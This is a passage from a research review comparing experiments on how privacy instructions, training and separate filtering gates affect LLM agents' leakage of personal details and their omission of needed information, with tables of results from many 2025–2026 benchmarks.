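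Models can also comply well with a ceiling and still disclose a lot needlessly. Fujita and colleagues included tasks such as hiring recommendations and loan advice, where a person's age or race should usually play no part. Models broke the ceilings in only 0.3% of these answers, but across all the rules and the prompts with no rule, 24% of answers revealed something about the attribute. One hiring recommendation for a 75-year-old landscape architect praised "over five decades of professional practice". The rule allowed the model to disclose the decade of her age, so the phrase complied, but the employer could infer from it that she was probably a senior.

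The full bans also made the answers somewhat less useful. For each model, GPT-4o rated 100 pairs of answers, one written with the ban and one without, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models averaged between 4.46 and 4.99 without the ban and between 4.23 and 4.59 with it, a mean loss of 0.51 points. GPT-4o saw the full profile but not the ban, so it may have marked answers down for leaving out information the ban forbade. Such omissions can still make an answer less useful to the user.

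Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest violation rate and lost the most quality, at 0.67 points, but violations and quality were not consistently related across the eleven models. Models almost never complied by refusing to answer. Under the ceilings and bans, the judge classed 91.7% of answers as complete, 8.0% as partial and 0.3% as refusals. Fujita and colleagues did not rate quality under the intermediate ceilings, so their results cannot show at which step the loss begins.

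### The same prohibition, stated more clearly

In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the rule more explicit while keeping the forbidden details the same. They asked five models to fill in a form for a software tool that prepares a product offer. Each prompt contained an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and the form had a field for each. The researchers counted all four as forbidden throughout. The prompts also contained material that encouraged the model, with varying insistence, to include these details. The table shows 95% confidence intervals.

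| Rule in the prompt | Sessions with a leak | Interval | DeepSeek models | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% (20 of 30) | 49–81% | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Share as little as possible | 60.0% (18 of 30) | 42–75% | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Do not send the four details unless authorised | 46.7% (14 of 30) | 30–64% | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| The ban applies to this purpose and recipient and overrides other notes | 26.7% (8 of 30) | 14–44% | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

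The intervals for neighbouring rules overlap heavily, but those for no rule and the most explicit rule do not. The whole decline in the average came from the two DeepSeek models, which went from leaking every time to never leaking. The three Claude models leaked about as often under the most explicit rule as under none.

Unreadable output from one Claude model does not explain this. The program could extract the form from only 14 of 24 responses by Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other 10 could not count as leaks. But the other two Claude models still leaked in 8, 7, 7 and 7 of 12 sessions. The experiment had too few sessions, and only one task, to rank the companies, but it does show that the same wording can work very well on some models and fail on others.

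The clearer rule improved compliance for the DeepSeek models. This result does not demonstrate the paradox, because the list of forbidden details never grew. The most explicit rule also specified which instruction to follow when two conflicted, which a stricter privacy limit does not do. Dong and colleagues did not score the quality of the product offers, so the effect on utility is unknown.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined what data an agent collects before it writes an answer. Each of its 1,182 cases uses invented records and has a minimum set of data needed for the task. For instance, if a user needs two laboratory results, an agent can request only those two fields or the whole patient record, including the home address. A case counted as a failure if the agent's tools returned listed private data outside the minimum. The study tested three instructions on Llama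 3.3 70B.

| Instruction | Cases with unnecessary private data |
|---|---|
| None | 29.4% |
| Think about whether this contains private information | 22.9% |
| Act as a privacy-aware assistant and expose nothing without authorisation | 20.6% |
| The same, with a list of protected categories and an order to refuse some requests | 16.8% |

Each more explicit instruction reduced unnecessary collection, measured against a fixed list. The last instruction names the protected categories and also requires the model to refuse requests to confirm such records about a named person, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its clearer wording from that of its stricter rule.

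It also does not show whether the agent became more selective or did less work, because Zhang and colleagues do not report task completion under the instructions. Without an instruction, Llama collected unnecessary data in 30.5% of the cases it completed and, by calculation, in about 25% of those it did not. Failing more tasks would therefore not lower the rate of unnecessary collection much by itself, but refusing tasks before opening any records would.

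The most explicit instruction also reduced failures in four other models, but more than half of the original failures remained in each. The failure rate fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Confidentiality warnings inside the data were less dependable than an instruction. The sensitive text carried such a warning in 44 cases. When the researchers later questioned the agents about these cases, five of the ten models disclosed the protected facts at least 3 percentage points more often than in other cases, and three disclosed them less often. This does not show that warnings cause leaks, because the marked and unmarked cases differed in content and a single marked case changes the rate by 2.3 points.

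Goel and Gurevych (2026) provide the best evidence, in *Capable but Careless*, that an explicit rule can protect privacy without reducing utility. They tested agents that work across a user's messages, calendar and other applications. In one scenario, an agent that should send a colleague a list of office supplies also includes personal items from the same shopping list. A restrictive instruction reduced leakage from 51.7% to 19.0%, and two more specific instructions reduced it to 16.2% and 15.8%. Under all three, the agents also included the required information more often.

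A higher threshold for disclosure cannot explain that combination, because withholding more of everything would also remove required details. The instructions probably helped the agents tell the relevant items from the rest, which corresponds to a higher sensitivity in the threshold model. Most of the gain came from having any instruction of this kind, and the more specific wording added only about three points. Goel and Gurevych had selected scenarios in which other agents completed the task and leaked, which left unusually large room for improvement.

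The form of a rule seems to matter even less when another party is actively trying to obtain the data. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR-Bench*, simulated conversations in which an agent had to share some facts with an outside system and protect others. They wrote the privacy rules in five forms:

- a list of forbidden fields
- a forbidden category, such as contact information
- a condition, such as sharing medications only with a clinician
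- a limit on detail, such as the country but not the city
- a prohibition that conflicts with the task

Averaged over the models, the best and worst forms of the rule differed by only about 5%, and rules with a condition did best. How the outside system asked its questions made a much larger difference.

The scoring may account for much of the apparent contradiction between this small gap and the large effect of task conflicts in Fujita and colleagues' experiment. Zheng and colleagues searched the conversations for the protected values and acknowledge that this misses paraphrases, especially under limits on detail and conflicting rules. In Fujita and colleagues' results, 82% of violations were identifiable only by inference, so a text search would have missed most of the failures behind the large effect.

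## Experiments that add a privacy instruction or privacy training

In 2023, Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise invented meetings in which some attendees discussed a secret about a colleague who joined later. Adding a privacy instruction cut the share of summaries that revealed the secret from 68% to 39%. The share that left out an important public announcement hardly changed, going from 11% to 10%.

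Later studies make the same kind of comparison with agents, testing a model before and after adding one privacy instruction or one round of privacy training. They can show whether the model becomes more careful, but not whether it obeys a strict rule better than a loose one, because they do not tighten a rule in steps.

### Leaks and omissions in agents' messages

The agents in *PrivacyAlign* receive a record of earlier tool calls and a few remembered facts about the user, then write a message or post. Two judge models mark whether it leaks anything sensitive and whether it omits anything the task needs. To keep the judges close to human norms, the researchers show them how people labelled two other responses to the same task. The shares of responses that leak, that omit something, and that do neither can add up to more than 100%, because some responses both leak and omit.

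The table gives the results on 200 test tasks, first without and then with a privacy instruction.

| Model | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | 10.8% → 16.5% | 57.9% → 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.9% → 21.1% | 17.3% → 19.0% | 56.9% → 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39.2% → 24.8% | 46.0% → 47.6% | 35.4% → 39.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% → 30.3% | 36.1% → 32.6% | 37.3% → 47.9% |
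| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% → 18.6% | 36.8% → 35.6% | 44.9% → 51.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 14.5% | 18.3% → 17.5% | 63.2% → 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% → 62.9% | 49.4% → 50.4% | 18.9% → 17.3% |

The instruction reduced leaks and raised the share of clean responses for all six frontier models, but had almost no effect on the small Qwen model. Some responses that stopped leaking were not clean because they omitted something the task needed. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share of responses without a leak rose by 11.3 points, with 6.5 points from clean responses and 4.8 from responses with an omission. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the share rose by 14.4 points, but only 3.7 came from clean responses. Its total omission rate barely changed because many of its responses had both leaked and omitted something, and the instruction mostly removed the leak and left the omission.

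Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have become more reluctant to share details in general. It started with three times as many leaks as omissions, so withholding more of everything would raise its share of clean responses even if it were no better at judging which details matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced both leaks and omissions, which suggests better judgment. These differences are small, though. Opus had omissions in about 11 more responses, and Sonnet and Flash Lite in about 3 more each. The judges are also less reliable on omissions. In the closest check against the researchers' own labels, kappa was 0.54 for leaks and 0.37 for omissions. Because the researchers kept only scenarios in which models had leaked, the leak rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

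### Sending fewer queries

An agent can also leak less because it does less. For *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 chains of questions for research agents that search both a company's private documents and the public web. Each answer supplies a term for the next question. For example, a private document gives 15% as the growth in traffic at Lee's Market, an invented company, and a later question asks about a public document that contains the same figure. Someone who sees all the agent's web queries may be able to work out the private figure even if no single query reveals it.

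A second model plays this observer, which sees only the web queries and tries to state private facts about the company. A chain counts as leaked if the observer gets at least one fact wholly or partly right, and as solved if the agent answers every question correctly. The researchers added an instruction warning the agent about this risk when it planned its searches.

| Model | Chains solved | Chains leaked |
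|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% → 44.5% | 34.0% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% → 50.1% | 33.4% → 27.2% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% → 51.6% | 39.6% → 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% → 58.3% | 42.9% → 34.8% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% → 25.6% | 19.1% → 17.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.6% → 60.8% | 9.7% → 1.9% |

Gurung and colleagues suggest that the instruction mainly made agents send fewer web queries and did little to change the queries' wording. Qwen3-4B's results fit this explanation. With the instruction, its average fell from 3.8 web queries per chain to 3.2, and its accuracy on web questions fell from 60.4% to 55.2%. Its accuracy on questions about the company's documents stayed at about 85%.

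A rough calculation shows how much of the drop in leakage this could explain. If every query had the same independent chance of causing a leak, going from 3.8 queries to 3.2 would lower the leak rate from 34.0% to

1 − (1 − 0.340)^(3.2/3.8) ≈ 29.5%.

That is about half of the actual fall to 25.5%. The rest could come from better wording, or from the agent dropping its most revealing queries first.

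Two further results support the link between queries and leaks. Gemma 3 4B, a weaker model, sent 0.3 web queries per chain without the privacy instruction and 1.1 with it, and its leak rate rose from 0.7% to 3.0%. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B for task success alone, the instruction no longer changed how much it searched (7.4 queries without it and 7.5 with it), and the leak rate stayed at 52%.

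These results are some of the clearest evidence that a privacy instruction can work by making an agent more cautious. The caution does not always reduce task success. With the instruction, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 31B solved fewer chains, but GPT-OSS-20B solved more and leaked less, so some of the searches it skipped were probably unnecessary.

### Three instructions in a fixed number of turns

Agents cannot leak less by sending fewer messages if the experiment fixes the number of messages. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, had pairs of agents talk for one or six turns about a task such as a negotiation with a landlord. Each agent had a memory of about 147 invented personal facts on average. Seven open models played the agent that starts the conversation, under three conditions:

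- no guidance on privacy
- a privacy instruction to consider the sender, the recipient and the task, and to include a detail only if sharing it fits the context
- a task instruction that stressed sharing every necessary piece of information, but nothing unnecessary or private

The researchers measured completeness, the share of needed facts that the agent disclosed, and leakage, the share of inappropriate facts that it disclosed. Their main figures count a fact only if the messages state every part of it, so the figures leave out vaguer disclosures.

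Over six turns, the privacy instruction reduced leakage with almost no effect on average completeness, which was 33.2% without it and 33.5% with it. The size of the reduction is unclear. Sharma and colleagues report an average reduction of about 61%, but the largest drop for any model was 2.0 percentage points, and for four of the seven models it was apparently no more than 0.2 points. Their other results imply an average leakage rate of about 2.3% without the instruction, so the average reduction could hardly be much more than 40%.

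The largest drop was for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, from about 4.9% to 2.8%. In one-turn conversations, the same instruction raised that model's leakage slightly, from about 1.6% to 1.9%. (The paper's table prints these rates ten times higher, which conflicts with its text.)

The task instruction, which pressed agents to be thorough, raised completeness by 5.7 points. It also raised leakage by 0.9 points, a relative increase of 39%, even though the same prompt included an instruction not to disclose private facts.

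### What the training rewards

Training can change what an agent writes as well as how much it sends. Gurung and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B. They rewarded both for searching in the right place and finding the right documents, but penalized only the second when a classifier judged that its latest queries leaked information, either alone or combined with earlier ones.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Chains solved | Chains leaked | Web queries per chain |
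|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Task reward only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Task reward with privacy penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

The version trained with the penalty leaked far less than the original model even though it sent more queries, so the improvement did not come from sending fewer queries. The share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

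The same model judged the leaks and labelled the classifier's training data, which could have made the result look better than it was. But when Gurung and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as the observer and judge on 100 chains, the leak rate still fell from 52.0% to 14.3%.

A reward that focuses on leaks can teach a model to withhold too much. *PrivacyAlign* compares two rewards on Nemotron-3-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters. The first came from a reward model trained on people's preferences and leak labels, but not on their omission labels. The second came from a frozen copy of Nemotron that was given people's comments on two other responses to the same task, including comments on what those responses left out.

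| Version of Nemotron | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| First reward | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Second reward | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The two trained versions have similar leak rates, but the first omits much more. Adding the privacy instruction to the first version reduced leaks further, to 18.1%, but raised omissions to 69.9% and lowered the clean share to 23.0%. The researchers had already included a penalty for very short responses in both rewards to stop the model from avoiding leaks by writing almost nothing.

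### Training a model to keep some details and drop others

*It Takes Two* (2026) builds the two aims into training separately. Its method, SELFCI, uses invented tasks in which each detail has a label that says whether the task needs it. The method works as follows:

1. The model reads the labels and writes a reason for each one, such as why an insurance appeal needs the diagnosis but not the salary.
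2. Two copies of the model act as teachers. Both see the whole task, but one also reads the reasons for keeping details and the other reads the reasons for withholding them.
3. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer without seeing any reasons.
4. At each token, the training program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of both teachers, and adjusts the student to bring them closer.

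At each position, the program minimises

λ · D(π ‖ π_keep) + (1 − λ) · D(π ‖ π_withhold),

where π is the student's probability distribution, π_keep and π_withhold are those of the teachers, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If the teachers stay fixed, the ideal student gives each token a probability proportional to π_keep^λ × π_withhold^(1−λ).

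Because this formula multiplies the two probabilities, a low probability from either teacher is enough to make a token unlikely. Suppose λ is 0.5 and both teachers give the diagnosis a probability of 20%, but one gives the salary 20% and the other gives it 0.05%. Before rescaling, the formula gives 20% for the diagnosis and 1% for the salary, so the student becomes twenty times as likely to write the diagnosis as the salary.

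The weight λ controls how strictly the trained model protects private details. Training with λ = 0 made the model protect them but leave out more of what the task needed, and λ = 1 had the opposite effect. The table shows results before and after training with λ = 0.5.

| Model | Leaves out private details | Includes needed details | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3% → 83.6% | 68.2% → 62.2% | 23.3% → 53.4% |
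| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% → 82.5% | 52.6% → 81.1% | 34.8% → 66.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 62.5% → 90.7% | 56.4% → 56.7% | 33.4% → 51.0% |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 58.1% → 85.2% | 65.8% → 64.1% | 36.2% → 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 39.5% → 71.5% | 55.9% → 68.5% | 18.4% → 49.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 43.8% → 77.8% | 68.5% → 58.6% | 27.4% → 43.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.9% → 82.2% | 75.3% → 69.3% | 26.0% → 57.3% |

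Every model improved on the combined measure, by 16 to 32 points. Most of the gain came from leaving out private details. The share of answers with the needed details rose for three models and fell for four, in one case by almost 10 points. The paper's claim that privacy improved without a loss of utility therefore holds for only some models.

The researchers also trained a model only to answer as if the private details were absent. After this training, the model protected privacy better but included the needed details much less often. The researchers suggest that hiding private details does not teach a model which of the remaining details to use.

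SELFCI also reduced leakage on the agent benchmark PrivacyLens, which the training had not used, for six of the seven models. For Qwen3-4B Instruct, for example, leakage fell from 56.6% to 47.1%. It rose slightly for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, from 25.8% to 26.8%, but this model also became much more helpful, with its average rating rising from 1.22 to 2.07 out of 3. Among its helpful answers, leakage fell from 44.8% to 30.4%. The original model had probably leaked so little partly because it often failed to do the task.

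All the training tasks had clear labels. Real requests often do not, and *It Takes Two* acknowledges that its data may miss this ambiguity.

### Training that weakens privacy

Training for another purpose can also make a model less protective of private details. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two answers that do the task equally well. In one example, a user asks about their last appointment, and both answers give the doctor, date and time. The "helpful" answer adds that the assistant noticed a discussion of back pain and found some articles about it, while the "control" answer only offers further help. The researchers trained one copy of each model on the helpful answers and another on the control answers.

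They then gave the models scenarios from PrivacyLens and asked whether it was acceptable to include a specific private detail in a message. The table shows how often the models gave the answer that protects privacy.

| Model | Before training | After helpful data | After control data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
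| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

The helpful data did far more damage than the control data in every model. Goel and colleagues report that the control models got worse by less than 1.5%, but three of them lost 10 to 16 points.

Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. First, the prompt that generated the "helpful" data asked for answers that cross boundaries, along with a note on which privacy norm each answer broke. Second, the test was a yes-or-no question to which the protective answer was always no. Random guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-4o mini's score of 1.6% means it said yes almost every time. The test cannot show whether the model lost the ability to tell acceptable disclosures from unacceptable ones or only became much more willing to say yes. On a second benchmark,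 where the models had to write messages using a store of personal memories, accuracy fell by only about 15% on average.

Training on ordinary public datasets had smaller but still substantial effects. Conversations about emotional experiences lowered the PrivacyLens score of GPT-4o mini by 24.3% relative to its starting value, and customer-support conversations lowered it by 17.1%. School mathematics problems made almost no difference. Removing the 10% of the emotional conversations that seemed most harmful to privacy, based on the model's internal activations, reduced the drop from 24.3% to 14.9%.

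After training on the emotional and customer-support data, models' scores on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2%, and the models did at least as well as before on a test of common sense. A developer who fine-tunes a model and reruns only such general tests would therefore miss the damage to privacy.

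## Experiments that add a separate gate

A model asked to both do a task and protect private details may attend only to the task. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy in Action* that GPT-4o recognised private details as sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked about them directly. When acting as an agent, it still leaked such details in 33.1% of cases, despite being instructed to respect privacy. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy. A separate gate makes disclosure a separate decision, which a developer can inspect and, in principle, make stricter.

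### PrivacyChecker, step by step

Wang and colleagues built a gate called PrivacyChecker, which takes an agent through three steps before it sends a message:

1. List every flow of information that the message might involve, with the five parts that contextual integrity distinguishes. In the insurance appeal, one flow would be health information about the patient, which the patient's agent sends to the insurer to support a claim.
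2. Decide whether each flow is appropriate, answer yes or no, and give a short reason. The diagnosis should get a yes and the salary a no.
3. Write the message, leaving out or making vaguer every detail that got a no.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues used a single prompt to have the agent's own model perform all three steps, so the gate was a separate step but not yet a separate component. They compared this prompt with a general privacy instruction on 493 PrivacyLens tasks. A judge rated helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

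| Model | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.06% → 8.32% | 2.69 → 2.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.08% → 7.30% | 2.58 → 2.35 |
| GPT-4.5 | 29.41% → 9.55% | 2.64 → 2.57 |
| o1 | 27.24% → 11.63% | 2.69 → 2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.76% → 24.20% | 2.68 → 2.65 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gate improves privacy without reducing utility. The losses in helpfulness are small, but the models whose leakage fell most also tended to lose the most helpfulness (the correlation is about 0.9 across all eight models). This suggests that the gate worked partly by making the agents withhold more. GPT-4o's leak rate among its helpful answers fell almost as far as its overall leak rate, from 33.56% to 9.22%, so the agents did not simply stop giving useful answers. Wang and colleagues did not count how many needed details the agents left out.

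Better judgment also contributed. When the models had to judge the flows without writing down their judgments, leakage rose from 8.32% to 11.36% for GPT-4o and from 15.91% to 30.63% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 without reasoning. When the researchers supplied a correct list of flows, leakage fell to 4.26% for GPT-4o and 9.76% for Qwen3. Neither change altered the standard for disclosure, so these differences came from how well the models applied it.

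This experiment added a gate but did not vary its strictness. The closest it came to a stricter rule was an optional guideline based on American privacy law. The guideline lowered GPT-4o's leakage to 7.30%, a drop of about five tasks out of 493, and did not lower the Qwen model's leakage.

The researchers also read the 36 tasks in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked. In 18 of them, the model listed the flow but wrongly approved it, and in 3 it missed the flow. Another 4 were problems with the automatic evaluation. In the remaining 11, the model correctly rejected the flow but included the detail anyway. A program that enforced the model's own verdicts could have prevented those 11 leaks, which is a good argument for putting the gate outside the agent.

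Wang and colleagues tested something close to a separate gate, using OpenAI's o3 model with live email and note-taking tools. The agent had to submit each draft to a checking tool and get its approval before sending. In 150 tasks with one agent, the tool lowered the leak rate from 26.3% to 5.3%, compared with 8.0% when the same checks were written into the agent's instructions. With two agents writing to each other, the leak rate was 8.7% with the tool and 6.7% with the instructions. The two methods differed by only three or four tasks in each setup, so the experiment does not show that a separate component protects better than a careful prompt.

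### A direct filter and a strict filter

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, varied strictness. They simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes, such as age, income and health insurance, taken from an American census survey. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant. After each conversation, the assistant's model summarized it, and in the memory condition the assistant could read the earlier summaries.

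The direct filter rejected any message from a simulated user that stated or confirmed one of the attributes. The strict filter also rejected messages that made some values of an attribute much more likely than others, and its judge model had access to the true values. The simulated user rewrote each rejected message. The user model's instructions also matched the filter in use. Both filters are idealized, since an ordinary product could hardly be this thorough.

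Leakage is the weighted share of attributes that a model could correctly infer from all the summaries after the last conversation. The table shows averages across two assistants, with each quality measure scored from 1 to 5. Coherence measures how well a response takes account of earlier conversations.

| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, no filter | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
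| Memory, direct filter | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Memory, strict filter | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| No memory, no filter | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |

For all four assistants in the study, leakage was highest with no filter, lower with the looser filter, and lowest with the strict one, which reduced it by 9 to 14 points in total. Leakage cannot fall to zero on this measure because some attributes have only two possible values, so a guess is often right. The strict filter prevented more leakage by blocking more, and moving from the looser filter to the strict one reduced quality slightly more per point of leakage prevented than adding the looser filter did. Under the strict filter, an assistant with memory was no more helpful or coherent than an unfiltered one without memory, although it leaked 6 points less.

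This experiment can't show whether the stricter filter was also obeyed better, because each message went through only after the filter's own judge had passed it. By that judge's standard, compliance was complete at both settings. The strict filter's judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample and the direct filter's judge on 92%, which gives no reason to think that the stricter rule was easier to enforce.

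A separate model labelled what users disclosed with and without the direct filter. With the filter, statements of an exact value fell from 6.0 to 0.3 per 1,000 words, but ranges and hints rose from 6.4 to 7.4. Some of the disclosure had therefore shifted to forms the filter allowed.

A gate that withholds a fact more often when the fact is embarrassing can also give an observer a clue. When the assistant raised health insurance under the direct filter, uninsured simulated users declined to discuss it 21% of the time and insured users 7%. After a refusal, the model's next guess was more often "not insured". It was right for 41% of the uninsured, up from 27% without a refusal, and for 71% of the insured, down from 90%. The simulated users chose when to refuse, so the refusals may not have caused the whole shift.

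Kaneko and colleagues got better results than with either filter by telling the assistant not to state, assume or ask to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. Leakage fell to 53%, the same as under the direct filter, but helpfulness was 4.3 and coherence 4.2. The instruction worked because much of the leakage came from a loop that depended on the assistant's assumptions. For example, a user mentions changing shifts, the assistant later takes shift work for granted, and the user confirms it and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. Removing the assumption breaks the loop, and users can still explain their problems.

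### A gate between memory and the agent

A gate can also act when an agent retrieves stored facts. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MilaMem, a prototype memory system that stores its input nearly word for word and returns the entries most relevant to a request. The gate is a language model that checks each entry before the agent sees it. It passes sensitive information only when the task clearly needs it, and withholds the entry in unclear cases.

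The test had 729 tasks in which an agent wrote a message to someone outside. The tasks contained 1,914 details that the agent should not disclose and 2,110 that it could. An answer counted as helpful if a judge rated it at least 2 out of 3.

| System | Forbidden details leaked | Allowed details used | Helpful answers | Helpful and free of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.20% | 26.45% | 33.88% | 33.20% |
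| Recent history in the prompt | 50.78% | 96.54% | 94.65% | 29.08% |
| MilaMem | 35.32% | 63.13% | 74.90% | 30.86% |
| MilaMem with the gate | 16.67% | 57.49% | 70.10% | 45.95% |

The gate kept back 357 forbidden details, but also 119 allowed ones. Leaks fell by 53% and the use of allowed details by only 9%, whereas blocking entries at random would have reduced both by the same proportion. Under the threshold model, merely moving the system's existing threshold would have lowered the use of allowed details to about 40%. Most of the gain therefore came from better selection, and some from extra caution. The share of helpful answers with a leak also fell, from 59% to 34%, so the reduction was not merely the result of answers becoming useless.

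Without the gate, every memory system in the study did worse on the combined measure than an agent with no memory, which is seldom helpful but has almost nothing to leak. With the gate, memory gave users a benefit over having no memory.

The result comes from one run at one level of strictness, and the researchers did not check the judges against human ratings. They also tested the gate only on MilaMem, which left out more than a third of the allowed details before the gate acted. The system that put the recent history into the prompt used nearly all the allowed details, so a gate there would have had more useful material to let through and more private material to block.

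HEAMS also tested a gate that applies a user's rule about storage, such as "Do not retain the user's health information". The researchers paired each of 96 facts with each of 12 such rules. Each rule banned one category, so every fact was forbidden under one rule and allowed under the other eleven. This design tests whether the gate applies the given rule, because a gate that avoided all sensitive topics would do badly. At most 15 of the 96 forbidden facts remained retrievable. The gate also dropped 164 of the 1,056 allowed cases.

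The error rate was about 16% for both kinds, but the gate blocked two permitted facts for every forbidden one. When most of what passes through a gate is permitted, even a fairly accurate gate makes most of its mistakes by blocking permitted facts. The rules differed in subject but not in strictness, so this experiment cannot show whether a stricter rule would have been obeyed better.

### Letting the user write the rule

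The remaining gates control what is sent to a remote model. In *Controlling What You Share*, Ramírez, Birch and Titov (2025) attach a privacy profile to each request, a few sentences describing what a local model may and may not pass on. The system follows the same steps as PAPILLON, except that the local model also checks its rewritten request against the profile. If the request fails the check, the local model answers alone and sends nothing.

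The experiment used real requests, 15,282 in total, with synthetic user profiles. A program randomly selected which details each user wanted to protect, and a language model wrote the profile in one of several tones. The main finding, that a trained small model could outperform a much larger untrained one, also held when the profiles were based on the answers of 43 survey participants.

The researchers trained three small models on successful examples. They counted details the profile forbade (protected) separately from those it allowed (authorised). Arrows show results before and after training.

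| Local model | Answers at least as good as GPT-4o's | Protected details sent | Authorised details sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 40.0% → 63.6% | 9% → 7% | 17% → 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5% → 62.3% | 20% → 5% | 48% → 29% |
| Llama 8B | 52.9% → 68.0% | 8% → 6% | 25% → 33% |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 66.6% | 12% | 56% |

After training, the two small Llama models sent fewer protected details and more authorised ones. Greater caution would have reduced both, so these models had become better at following the profile. Mistral sent three quarters fewer protected details and two fifths fewer authorised ones, which suggests a mixture of better judgment and more blocking.

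The trained Llama 8B also leaked half as much as the untrained 70B model, but this comparison makes it look slightly better than it was. Training raised its score on the threshold model's sensitivity measure from about 0.7 to 1.1, but the 70B model still distinguished the two kinds of detail slightly better, at about 1.3. The 8B model leaked less because it sent far fewer details of either kind, and it was already less likely than the 70B model to send them before training.

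Part of the improvement in the answers came from training the local model to combine replies, but better local writing cannot explain all of it. Ramírez and colleagues trained a Llama 8B only to imitate the remote model's answers, and it matched GPT-4o on 51.2% of requests, compared with 68.0% for the full system. The main results omit the share of requests that the local model handled without the remote model.

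Even after training, the gate's defaults about privacy sometimes overrode the user's preferences. The models were more likely to leak a protected detail if another model had rated it appropriate to share in that context. Training reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Llama 8B never leaked an email address, but it leaked 12% of protected facts about religion and 10% of those about habits.

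The paper's worked example has the same fault. A user asks for a personal description to be rewritten and forbids any mention of liking the outdoors, but the supposedly compliant request says that the user enjoys "spending time outdoors".

The study did not deliberately vary strictness, but random choices made some profiles more restrictive than others. The data could therefore show whether the gate complies better with more restrictive profiles, but the published averages pool all the profiles.

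### When the private fact is the evidence

Huang and colleagues included 950 medical exam questions in their benchmark, DelegateCI-Bench. They marked the clinical facts that decide each answer and added personal details irrelevant to it.

They compared their trained rewriter with PAPILLON and with PUFT, a method that prompts a local model to separate essential from non-essential details. In the results below, Llama 3.1 8B combined the remote reply with the original question.

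| Method | Requests with a leak | Needed details kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | – | – | 60.7% |
| PAPILLON | 46.7% | 61.7% | 49.2% |
| PUFT | 28.5% | 41.9% | 62.8% |
| Trained rewriter | 4.2% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o with the full question | – | 100% | 79.5% |

PAPILLON produced worse answers than using the local model alone. PUFT leaked less than PAPILLON but also removed more of the evidence, and the remote model added only two points to the local score. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PUFT kept 27.8% of the needed details and gained 1.7 points.

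The trained rewriter leaked the least private information and kept the most evidence, so its advantage over the other two came from better selection of what to keep and remove. It still scored almost 13 points below GPT-4o given the full question. PAPILLON kept more evidence than PUFT but was much less accurate, so accuracy does not depend only on the share of evidence kept. Rewriting can distort a clinical description even when it keeps most of the facts.

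The trained rewriter can also invent details, which a gate that only deletes text cannot do. In 6.6% of the rewriter's outputs, a judge found a sensitive detail that the original did not contain or imply. One rewrite added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a sick child.

The leak rates depend on the labels too. When GPT-4o-mini compared original and rewritten requests without labels showing what the task needed, it found some kind of leak in 68.4% of the trained rewriter's outputs. Most of these leaks were combinations of clues that could identify a person. Some of those clues were probably evidence the rewriter was supposed to keep.

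Huang and colleagues compared different gates rather than one gate at several levels of strictness. The closest they came was retraining their gate without credit for letting needed details through. That version leaked less because it blocked more.

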